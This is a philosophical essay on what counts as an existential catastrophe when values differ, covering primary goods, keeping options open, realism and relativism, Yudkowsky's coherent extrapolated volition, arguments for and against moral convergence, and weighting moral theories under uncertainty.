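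Whether a civilisation can last has to stay separate from the question of what it is for. Once an evaluator has named a purpose, part of the second question becomes factual too. Daly's "enough" could be stated as an amount of food and energy per person. Pettit's freedom from domination is harder to state in factual terms, because it depends on whether one person can interfere *arbitrarily* with another, and "arbitrarily" is at least partly evaluative.

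Philosophers on both sides can agree that a thick word has some factual requirements. Nobody can be generous without giving something, and a civilisation that is certain to collapse permanently within fifty years isn't viable on any ordinary view. Facts can therefore rule out a civilisation's viability but can't establish it by themselves.

### What nearly every view rejects

We could also leave the value words in and count only outcomes that are bad under nearly every set of values. *Existential risk as common cause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. The end of all life would destroy art and prevent any more of it, so this person has a reason to reduce existential risk. The same reasoning works for almost anything else a person might value. The essay uses Caspar Oesterheld's list of more than a hundred things people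 might value, from abundance and achievement to wealth, welfare and wisdom.

Its conclusion is that people with very different values should make preventing extinction a priority, provided that extinction is fairly likely to happen fairly soon and we can do something about it. This is a stronger claim than that extinction is bad. The essay states 70% confidence in this argument and lists the people who can ignore it. The last column below adds a separate question, whether those people would still have a reason to call A bad.

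| Who can ignore the argument | Why | Whether A is still bad for them |
|---|---|---|
| People who are nearly certain that nothing can affect extinction | Their efforts would be wasted | Yes |
| Egoists, and people who put those close to them first | Distant others count for little or nothing | Yes, because A kills them and those close to them |
| Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers | They think we should honour values in how we act, not promote as much of them as possible | Usually |
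| People who reject probabilities or expected value in moral decisions | They won't multiply a small chance by a huge loss | Usually |
| People who think that only a certain amount of good matters | Anything beyond that amount adds nothing | Only if A leaves the world short of it |
| People most worried about vast future suffering | Extinction is not the worst outcome | Depends on what they expect the future to hold |
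| Antinatalists and absolute negative utilitarians | They think life is generally bad | Not overall, though they may deplore the deaths |
| People who think humanity does more harm than good | The world would be better off without us | No |
| Nihilists | Nothing is good or bad | No |

Many of these people reject only the call to action. A Kantian can think extinction would be terrible without accepting a duty to spend a career preventing it. The overlap is therefore wider on what counts as a catastrophe than on what to prioritize.

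The essay nearly included people with a person-affecting view on the list too, but left them off because a 1% chance of extinction within a lifetime might be enough to give them a reason to act. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. In the comments, one reader said that preventing those deaths might cost $100,000 a life, against $3,500 for a malaria charity, and another cited estimates below $1,000 for work on AI. So for most of these people, whether preventing extinction is a priority depends on disputed costs. The exception is Epicureans, who think that death is not bad and so would see much less reason to pay to prevent it.

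Another commenter raised the more serious objection that the argument works just as well with bad things in place of good ones. Suffering, cruelty and injustice are bad, extinction would end them, and so extinction is good. The commenter thought that people agree more about these evils than about what is good. The essay's defender doubted that many people make opposing such evils their primary value. But almost everyone thinks that some things are good and others bad, so by their values extinction is bad in one respect and good in another. Each person has to weigh the two to reach an overall verdict, and the overlap argument was supposed to make that weighing unnecessary.

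Most people who do the weighing probably still conclude that A is bad, so the overlap settles A for them, but it settles little else. The art lover need not object to being replaced by machines in D if the machines paint. C destroys freedom and democracy but preserves health and security, and someone with the total view may think its comfortable subjects are better off than most people have ever been. Hardly any view counts the agony in E as good, but many imply that it is acceptable for the sake of a civilisation that is otherwise so happy. Too many people admire B and F for either to count as bad by this standard. A future in which everybody was in permanent agony would come closer to unanimous rejection than any of the six.

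Somebody also has to decide how much agreement counts as "nearly every view". In the public opinion surveys, about three in ten people did not call extinction bad, so a rule that required 90% agreement would leave out even A, while one that required 60% would include it. Counting moral theories instead of people would give yet another answer. Any such rule also leaves out losses that matter enormously to only a few, such as the disappearance of a small people's language.

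### Goods that serve almost any aim

People who want different things often need the same means. The political philosopher John Rawls called these means primary goods. He used them to compare how well off people would be under different institutions without deciding whose plan of life was best. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want. He includes health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and wealth among them.

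MacAskill extends this idea to whole societies. He suggests that some things would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for, and offers a provisional list of five:

- plenty of material wealth
- scientific knowledge and advanced technology
- enough coordination to prevent war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

These goods are part of what he calls viatopia, a halfway stage that puts a society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection would be one version. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. He prefers aiming for viatopia to designing a utopia, because past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations. He also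 prefers it to solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because advanced AI could bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to choose among them.

Oesterheld's list includes asceticism, austerity, frugality and simplicity, alongside abundance, technology and wealth. A society that wants to live simply could use the ability to avoid war, but it might not want abundance, which could tempt its children away from the life it values, or the technology that makes abundance possible. If it also wanted to be self-sufficient, it would have little use for trade.

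Rawls argued that a claim to wealth does no harm to individuals who want little, because nobody has to accept more than they want. A monk can give away his own money, but not the wealth of the society around him. Nor can a society easily unlearn how to make a weapon. At most, it could store the knowledge and hope that nobody used it. So although abundance is useful to people who may want it later, it is an obstacle for people whose aim is to live without it.

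At the other extreme, some people value growth far more than MacAskill's list requires. According to Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that small, lasting improvements in economic growth are among the most important choices we make today. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7.2 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 1% is only 2.7 times as large. Someone who accepts Cowen's argument sees the slower growth as a great loss, though the ascetic society may be relieved to have avoided the faster growth.

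Almost nobody wants a catastrophe, but people disagree about which events are catastrophes. This makes even low catastrophic risk, seemingly the least controversial item on the list, a disputed standard. If B, in which technological progress stops, counts as a catastrophe, a society could reduce its catastrophic risk by ensuring that progress never stopped, and the ascetics would object to that as well.

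MacAskill offers his list as something to aim for, not as a test of what counts as a catastrophe. If we used it as a test, A would fail, because it leaves no society to have any of the goods, and F would pass. B has peace and probably enough wealth, but its science has stopped. E can have everything on the list, and so can the machine civilisation in D if we count it as a society. So can C, since a permanent dictatorship could be rich, scientifically advanced, peaceful and safe. C would fail a test based on Rawls's goods for individuals, which include freedom of thought and free choice of occupation, but neither of these is among MacAskill's five goods for societies.

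MacAskill also lists conditions that would help a society steer itself towards good futures: many futures remain possible, people are able and motivated to reflect on their values, better arguments win over time, decisions help people achieve what they value, and there is enough stability to protect these arrangements. C lacks most of these because its subjects have no say. But the list matters less to someone who thinks B is already good, since a society needs to steer only if it still has a better future to reach.

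### Keeping options open

Keeping many futures possible appeals to people who aren't sure what is good, because they may not need to rank the futures yet, as long as they avoid losing any of them. Sometimes we can even compare two situations without ranking any futures. If one leaves open every future that the other does, and more, it leaves more options whatever anyone's values are. By this test, A leaves fewer options than any of the others, because nobody is left to choose anything.

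The test rarely settles other comparisons. In B, people can change their government but not their technology. In C, the ruler might change the technology, but the subjects can never change the ruler, so neither set of options contains the other. E rules out ever ending the agony, and D rules out a human future, but neither loss includes the other. To compare either pair, we have to count or weigh the options.

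The number of options depends on how finely we divide the future. Suppose a dictator allows 500 styles of music and no elections, while a free society has three styles of music and two political parties. If every combination of style and ruling party counts as a separate option, the dictatorship has 500 and the free society has six. To rank the free society higher, we would have to say that a change of government is a bigger difference than a change of music, which is a judgement about what matters. Counting also ignores how likely each future is, which is why Greaves measures potential by expected value. But expected value depends on how good each future is, so we would again need a theory of what is good.

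The value of keeping an option open also depends on whether people survive to use it and use it well. In the earlier example of handing over control to machines, waiting raised the expected value from 80 to 100 because people would learn whether the machines were good successors. That assumed waiting was safe, but if it carried a 20% chance of extinction, its expected value would be 80, the same as handing over control immediately. People would also gain nothing by waiting if they ignored what they learned.

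Some options, such as becoming a civilisation of torturers, are worth losing. An option that people would never deliberately choose may still come about by accident or force. A free society with a 1% chance per century of falling under a permanent dictatorship has about a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. To keep self-government available for that long, people would have to close off the option of dictatorship.

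MacAskill's conditions conflict. Forethought lists "preserving optionality" alongside enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. A constitution that nobody can easily overturn protects most futures by excluding the ones its opponents want. He could reply that "not easily" still leaves room for slow and careful change. That would help people who want to amend the constitution, but not people who want to live under a religious law that forbids amendments. Calling their future an acceptable loss would require a value judgement.

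Even a perfect constitution can't always keep every option open. An entirely human future in the reachable universe becomes impossible if machines spread through it, and a permanent ban on conscious machines rules out a future with them. A century-long ban would keep both futures possible for humanity, but most people alive today would die before it ended, so for them it would rule out a future with conscious machines as surely as a permanent ban.

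## Whether reflection would bring agreement

Keeping options open would be most useful if people eventually agreed on which were worth keeping. Whether they would agree depends partly on what they are disagreeing about now when one person calls an event an existential catastrophe and another denies it.

People sometimes disagree about a fact. In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, two readers disagreed about whether it would count as extinction if everyone moved their mind onto a computer and no biological humans remained. Two people could share all their values and still differ here if one thinks a copied mind is the same person and the other thinks the person has died.

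Other disagreements remain after the facts are settled. One reader suggested that for Christians, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. A non-Christian replied, "It's not one for me, but it might be for somebody else." The reply is natural, but it commits the speaker to one side of an old dispute about what value judgements are.

### Facts, standards and attitudes

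Evaluators 1 and 2 agreed on every probability, but Evaluator 1 called permanent confinement to Earth an existential catastrophe and Evaluator 2 welcomed it. According to moral realism, there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, so at most one of the evaluators is right. The same is true of two climbers who disagree about whether a peak is above 8,000 metres.

Relativists think that a value judgement is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a person's values or a culture's. The evaluators can both be right, each by their own standard. Relativism fits the expected-value test well, since the test has a separate result for each evaluator. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made value "deliberately subjective" in their definition. But using the test doesn't commit anyone to relativism, since a realist can apply it and add that only one evaluator has the correct values.

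A common objection to relativism is that it implies the evaluators don't disagree. If Evaluator 1 means "a catastrophe by my standard" and Evaluator 2 means "not a catastrophe by mine", each can accept what the other says, just as two people on the phone can accept that it is raining in Oslo and sunny in Madrid. Yet the evaluators do have something to argue about, since humanity can't both leave Earth and stay there for good.

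Expressivists explain the conflict without appealing to facts about value. On their view, calling an event a catastrophe expresses an attitude towards it, such as a determination to prevent it. In a 1937 example from the philosopher Charles Stevenson, two people are planning an evening together, and one wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. Neither has said anything false, but they can't both have their way. However, people who argue about outcome B, the peaceful billion years on Earth, worry that they might be mistaken and seem to be trying to find something out, which is difficult for expressivists to explain. An expressivist can answer that these people are worried that their attitude depends on ignorance or clashes with their other attitudes.

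MacAskill thinks we can usually translate between realism and antirealism, which denies that there are objective facts about value. Where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak of the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. This translation preserves most of what people want to say about good futures, but realists and antirealists should expect different things from reflection. People who start with different values may still come to agree if there is a moral fact for them all to find, as astronomers in different countries found the same planets. Without such a fact, they will agree only if their starting values are similar enough or they influence one another along the way.

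### Whether both sides mean the same thing

People can also seem to disagree because they use a word differently. In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built a thought experiment on this possibility to challenge a kind of realism that treats moral facts as natural facts, like facts about health. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes that such a realist has to explain why a word like "right" refers to one natural property and not another, and that many do so with a causal theory.

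*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives an example of such a theory, on which "right" refers to whatever property of actions causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If we praise actions because they maximise happiness, "right" refers to maximising happiness. On a planet very like ours where people praise actions because they fulfil duties, "right" refers to fulfilling duties. If an Earthling says it is right to break a promise when this would make people happier, and a visitor from the other planet says it is not, then on the causal theory both statements are true and the speakers are not disagreeing.

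We accept this result for some words. In Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth story, the rivers of another planet contain a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different, and it seems fine to say that people there mean something else by "water". Saying the same about "right" seems mistaken, because the Earthling and the visitor are still arguing about whether to break the promise. Horgan and Timmons concluded that we should reject the kind of realism that leads to this result.

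Some realists accept the awkward result that the speakers do not disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who hold this view despite our intuitions. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the argument against Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to explain the intuitions away. The Moral Twin Earth argument doesn't apply to realists who reject causal theories of moral words, so it leaves open whether there are facts about value.

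Such speakers could be found on Earth. Suppose one community has always used "catastrophe" for the loss of future welfare and another has used it for the loss of a simple way of life. When they argue about B, it would be strange to tell them that they agree.

Philosophers often infer that if two people really disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. In R. M. Hare's example, a missionary lands among cannibals. Both use "good" to praise people, but the missionary praises the meek and the cannibals praise whoever has collected the most scalps. Hare thought the word must have the same meaning for both, since they would clearly be disagreeing. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reply that people can mean different things and still disagree, because they may be disputing how a word *should* be used.

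One of Plunkett and Sundell's examples is an argument about whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker uses a broad definition of torture, and the other uses a narrow one that requires pain like that of organ failure. Both know exactly what waterboarding involves, and what each says is true by their own definition. They keep arguing because what people call torture affects how they treat prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation and think people often engage in one without realising it.

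"Existential catastrophe" is a good candidate for such a negotiation, since the label attracts attention and money. One way to check is to give each side its own word. Evaluator 1 could call confinement a "1-catastrophe", and Evaluator 2 could agree while denying that it is a "2-catastrophe". If they had been disputing only the word, the argument would end there, but presumably they would go on arguing about whether to prevent confinement.

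Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are of this kind. But he thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say that people negotiate the best use of a term on the basis of its existing social role. Rast's objection seems right about B. Bostrom wants the word "catastrophe" to cover a plateau because he thinks a plateau would be terrible, and the donations the word would bring in are not his reason for thinking so. Better vocabulary would therefore clarify the argument but not end it.

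### The long reflection

Ord's plan for humanity in *The Precipice* has three stages. First, people reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, a state he calls existential security. Next, they work out what kind of future would be best, in a period he calls the long reflection. They set about achieving that future only after this reflection.

Everyone may contribute to the reflection, which Cremer and Kemp describe as a patient, collective discussion. People would argue, learn and change their minds, perhaps for centuries, while living ordinary lives and avoiding irreversible steps. Ord hopes they would reach a true answer or, if there are no moral truths, the answer people would converge on under ideal conditions. He allows that even convergence may be impossible. The aim would then be to reconcile the remaining views as well as possible.

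This is more an outline than a procedure, since it doesn't specify who decides that an argument has won or how long the discussion should last. If people refused to take any irreversible step until the discussion ended, and it never did, the result could look very much like B.

Somebody would also have to stop people from acting before the reflection finished. A single group that left to settle distant stars could end the reflection for everyone in that part of space. Preventing this might take a strong world government, which people might be unable to dissolve afterwards.

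### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people should request of an AI far more intelligent than themselves. He proposed that the AI do the reflecting, by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knows this will not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision from his "volition", which is what he would ask for if he knew the facts. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to hate less, and if he did, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky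 therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

The inputs are the minds of everyone alive at the start. Yudkowsky would include everyone because he thinks no programmer deserves a larger say than anyone else. If terrorists were writing such a program and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future, he would advise them to include all of humanity and to extrapolate beyond their present beliefs. They would give him the same advice, since he would ignore any request to include only people who shared their religion. People not yet born and animals get no input, though the result might give others a say later.

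The machine then predicts how each person's wishes would develop, including through conversation with others. It tracks three ways the prediction can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person might come to want any of several things. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

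The next step is to look for wishes that many people would share. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

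Because of that asymmetry, the machine could have reason to block all six test outcomes. Each is a narrow slice of the possible futures, and each might have a determined minority against it even after reflection, including outcome F, the common-sense utopia. People would then learn much about which futures to avoid but little about which to pursue.

Yudkowsky meant the output to be only a first step. The procedure could be rewritten or replaced with something else, such as a constitution, based on people's extrapolated wishes. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

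Two days after writing his essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky disowned parts of it. He decided that he had confused a good first step with a good place to live, and that his rules about how much agreement to require belonged mainly to the second. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists another main problem, that human values may not converge.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to care about being good. The other 80% might allow anyone with a powerful computer to create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm the 80%. They might also vote to exclude the 20%. He admitted that his procedure permitted these outcomes but declined to rule them out with a list of rights, saying that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

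Reflection might also have several stable results, each best by its own standard, and a small choice by the programmers could determine which one humanity got. Yudkowsky was content with this as long as all of them were pleasant to live in. Anyone who thinks one of them would be an existential catastrophe has reason to be more concerned than he was.

### The case for convergence

Parfit was the best-known recent defender of the hope that reflection would bring people to agree. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival approaches to ethics lead to the same principles. One comes from Kant, another judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, and the third judges them by how well things would go if everyone followed them. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

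He also claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences such as self-interest. Nobody has ever met these conditions, so present disagreement doesn't refute him. People may disagree about many things because they don't meet the conditions. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects.

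Parfit pointed out that few people had ever worked on ethics without relying on religion, so the subject was still young. He thought it was too soon to say whether people who study it would come to agree, as mathematicians do. This uncertainty is a good reason not to give up on agreement, though it counts equally against being confident that they will reach it.

His theory is also mainly about which principles people should follow. People could agree about right action but still disagree about the Good, and verdicts on the six test outcomes depend on the Good. Parfit's own experience with that question is less encouraging. He spent decades looking for what he called Theory X, a theory for evaluating populations of different sizes that would not imply the Repugnant Conclusion or something equally implausible. Neither he nor anyone else has found a version that most philosophers accept.

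### The case against it

The philosopher Sharon Street's influential argument against realism, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), starts from the observation that natural selection has shaped what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so most of us think we should care for our children.

A realist has to say how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the facts about value. If there is no relation, it would be an enormous coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near the truth. The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the facts, but Street thinks our values have a simpler explanation. Caring for children, for example, helped people to leave descendants whether or not it was objectively good.

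Reflection can't easily remove natural selection's influence on our values, because we test each value against others that selection has also shaped. Street quotes Darwin's remark that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If those women reflected on this duty, they might find that it fitted with everything else they believed.

A defender of Parfit can reply that natural selection also gave us minds that can prove theorems about infinite sets, though such proofs never helped anyone survive. Perhaps moral reasoning can go beyond its origins in the same way. Concern for strangers on the other side of the world is an example, since it is hard to see how selection could have favoured it directly.

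Street's argument threatens agreement among humans less than agreement between humans and bees. People share an evolutionary history, so they might still converge even if there are no objective facts about value. But her own view gives a reason to doubt that they would. She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. A Caligula who enjoyed torturing people, and whose values were perfectly consistent, would then be making no mistake. On this view, reflection only makes a person's values more consistent, so he might still see nothing wrong with the agony in outcome E.

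### How likely people are to converge and act on it

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence), in which most people with power reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and that view motivates them to act. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that this looks unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions.

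They give little weight to existing agreement because much of it is about goods that serve almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks the satisfaction of preferences matters can both support building a hospital. Once everyone is healthy and technology can reshape minds, the first person might want to fill the universe with minds in undifferentiated bliss, and the second might consider those minds nearly worthless because they want so little.

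People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation that ended the church's support for polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such pressure can produce real agreement, but that doesn't show that reflection would produce the same agreement.

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must be close together, whatever directions they choose. If they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction can leave them very far apart. Parfit's climbers get closer as they go higher only because their mountain has a single peak. Without a shared peak, people who reflect for longer may end up disagreeing more.

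Past moral progress might suggest that reflection leads people towards the same moral views. Over the last few centuries, slavery has become illegal almost everywhere and attitudes to women have improved. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that modern people are bound to see a trend towards modern values as progress. The trend might have been different if, for example, the industrial revolution had begun in China. Progress also looks less steady by the standards of some moral theories. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so on the total view, the move to smaller families was arguably an enormous loss. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion farmed land animals a year.

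Their main argument covers realism and antirealism in turn. If realism is true, the correct view will probably strike most people as strange, and they may not want to act on it. Some philosophers think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what morality requires, just as many of us would rather not hear a lecture on how much we should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. In that case, people might learn the truth and carry on as before.

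If antirealism is true, people have less trouble acting on their considered values but less reason to end up with the same ones. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to settle which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Forethought says that expecting shared human preferences to lead them to the same answer is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. As a rough illustration, if reflection left ten independent questions open and two people had an 80% chance of agreeing on each, they would have only about an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten.

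Small differences in values can prevent agreement about catastrophes as well as about the best future. Suppose each of these utilitarians values their own ideal future at 100, the other's at 1 and extinction at 0, and gives each of the two ideal futures a probability of one half. Each then expects a value of 50.5. If the other's ideal becomes permanent, that falls to 1, a loss of about 98%. Each would therefore regard the other's ideal future as an existential catastrophe, even though their philosophies are almost the same.

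If the pair were less fussy, and each valued the other's ideal at 80, the loss would be only about 11%. So whether reflection has to bring complete agreement or only rough agreement depends on how much people value a future that is close to their ideal but does not match it.

Many people expect humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or machines, a middle position that Moorhouse and MacAskill find less plausible than it sounds. If the target is narrow, shared human nature is too weak to guide everyone to it. Something about the world itself, such as the strength of the arguments, would have to guide them, and it might guide machines as well. This supports Carlsmith's point that someone who rejects outcome D, replacement by sentient machines, because of small differences in values can't assume that a human future would be better.

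### Why wealth and good advice may not be enough

Advanced AI might make people vastly richer, which could plausibly make them more generous too. Most selfish wants become less urgent as a person satisfies them, but someone who wants to help others can always find more people to help. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they spend on themselves, and in proportion to what they give away. Suppose also that once they have spent a million dollars on themselves, the next dollar would be equally satisfying either way. They will then give away everything beyond that million, which is 99.9% of a billion-dollar fortune.

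Forethought accepts that spending will shift towards whatever wants are hardest to satisfy, but those wants need not be altruistic. A person might think that two thousand years of bliss are twice as good as one thousand, or want to own more galaxies than a rival. Today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion or so would yield at a 5% return. Future billionaires may have many more ways to spend money on themselves.

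Generosity also has to be directed at the right goals. A rich religious believer may spend all their spare money on converting the galaxy, and an equally rich environmentalist may spend theirs on keeping it untouched. Wealth would let each of them pursue a goal that the other thinks would ruin the future. If they were poor, they would both be occupied with getting food and medicine.

Better advice might not bring agreement either. A superintelligent adviser could correct factual and logical errors, which would probably settle many disputes. But people choose their advisers, and today's politicians usually choose ones who share their outlook. Some people would want an adviser to reason only within their religion. Others would not care what they would conclude after more reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone choosing a birthday present for their partner. After countless years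 of ethical reflection, this person might conclude that their partner's interests deserve no special weight, but few people told this now would cancel the present.

Altruists might still benefit from patience over a long enough period. People who care about the distant future save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. But selfish people and fanatics can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come before the savings have built up.

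These arguments are persuasive reasons not to count on convergence, but weaker reasons to predict that it will fail. Nobody has tried careful reflection with good information on anything like this scale. Forethought is more hopeful about a future where only some people converge on the right values and then bargain with the rest.

### Deciding what to protect before knowing what it is for

Even if reflection would eventually bring agreement, Ord's plan places reflection late. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is circular. Humanity is supposed to become safe first and define its potential afterwards, but an existential risk is a threat to that potential. Until we know what our potential is, we can't tell what threatens it, or when the threats are small enough for the reflection to begin.

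They also give what they call a reasonable reply. Hardly anyone wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures at once, so we can recognise some losses before we have a theory of what we are losing. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that the more obvious an emergency is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to agree about it.

Outcome A, the early painless extinction, fits the reply best. If everyone is dead, nobody can reflect, and a mistaken decision to allow it could never be corrected. So even someone who suspects that extinction would be better has some reason to wait and check. That reason is weaker for someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering, because people and animals would go on suffering during the wait, and it doesn't apply to someone who is already certain that extinction would be better.

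The reply applies less clearly to outcome C, the permanent dictatorship. C ends the collective discussion, since the subjects could never act on its result, but the dictator could still reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay thought that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what is truly valuable and mostly achieve it. Anyone that confident of convergence can't reject every dictatorship in advance on the ground that it stops humanity from finding the best future. They would need another objection to C, such as the value of self-government.

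People in B would have a billion years for discussion. If they concluded that they should stay on Earth, they would have lost nothing by their own standards, but if they concluded that they should settle the galaxy, they would be unable to. The reflection is meant to determine, among other things, whether B is a catastrophe, so calling B a catastrophe beforehand assumes part of the answer.

D would end human reflection, though the machines might continue to reflect. If they respond to moral arguments, and if good arguments lead every kind of mind to agree, they might reach the conclusions people would have reached. Nobody could be confident in advance that either condition holds. This uncertainty supports Christiano's case for delaying a handover, but it doesn't show that D itself would be a loss.

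In E, the vast happy civilisation with a suffering minority, people could reflect for as long as they liked and conclude that the agony was intolerable, but by stipulation it would never stop. Someone who hasn't decided how to weigh agony against happiness therefore has reason not to make E permanent, though whether doing so would be a catastrophe still depends on how the two are weighed. F leaves people free to go on arguing, so it could be a good place to hold a long reflection. It would raise the same worry only if nobody could ever change it.

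The reply therefore works best for losses that would stop people from reflecting or from acting on what they decide. Even for these losses it is not neutral, because someone who believes that scripture has already revealed the best future sees little value in centuries of open discussion and may consider it a danger to the faith.

Cremer and Kemp add that agreement about a danger doesn't bring agreement about what to give up to avoid it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hardly anyone wanted the virus to spread, but people disagreed bitterly about how much freedom and schooling to sacrifice to slow it. The same would be true of efforts to reach existential security, and people already disagree about how far to slow technology down. Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. Whoever steers will have to make such choices before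 there is time to think them through, and some may be impossible to undo later.

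## Combining conflicting values into one verdict

People may have to act before reflection brings them to agree, if it ever does, but they could still adopt a rule that turns conflicting values into one verdict. The conflict might be within one person, who can't decide whether Evaluator 1 or Evaluator 2 has the right values, or between people who have each made up their minds. Barrett and Schmidt (2024) point out in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* that philosophers have mostly studied these problems separately, the first in ethics and the second in political philosophy.

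A rule for one person can weight each set of values by the person's credence in it, or how likely they think it is to be correct. A rule for a group usually weights views by how many people hold them, but a view that 90% of people hold may have little chance of being right. Fairness also matters more in groups. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, accept that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, find that work on aligning AI with human values tends to blur the distinction between individual and group rules, because it often deals with moral uncertainty by combining different people's views.

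### Weighting theories by credence

The simplest rule for one person is to follow whichever theory they find most likely. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10% to egoism. If the 90% is divided equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, so egoism is the most likely single theory and a person following the rule would act selfishly.

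Choosing the option that is most likely to be right avoids this problem but ignores how much is at stake. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. One option is fine if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter but extremely wrong if it does, and a second is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain it is slightly wrong.

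MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. For each option, we multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by our credence in that theory and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total. This treats moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts.

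Consider someone with 10% credence in Evaluator 1's values and 90% in Evaluator 2's. By the figures in the earlier table, permanent confinement to a stable Earth changes expected value by −295.2 for Evaluator 1 and +14 for Evaluator 2. The combined change is

0.1 × (−295.2) + 0.9 × 14 = −29.5 + 12.6 = −16.9

Confinement is therefore bad overall, even though this person is 90% sure it would be an improvement. The theory they find unlikely determines the verdict because much more is at stake under that theory.

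### How the choice of scale settles the verdict

The sum assumes that a point is worth the same to both evaluators, but each evaluator's figures only record how that evaluator compares one future with another. Suppose we put both sets of values on a scale from 0 for the worst of the four futures to 1 for the best, by dividing Evaluator 1's figures by 1,000 and Evaluator 2's by 100. The sum becomes

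0.1 × (−0.2952) + 0.9 × 0.14 = −0.03 + 0.126 ≈ +0.10

Choosing a different scale has made confinement good overall, even though the person's credences and both evaluators' beliefs haven't changed.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rescaling of this kind. In each decision, he would treat every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad, much as an election counts every vote equally however strongly people feel. The economist Amartya Sen had objected to a similar rule for combining people's preferences. He said that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as one that gives the worst option 0 and makes the scores of all the options add up to 1.

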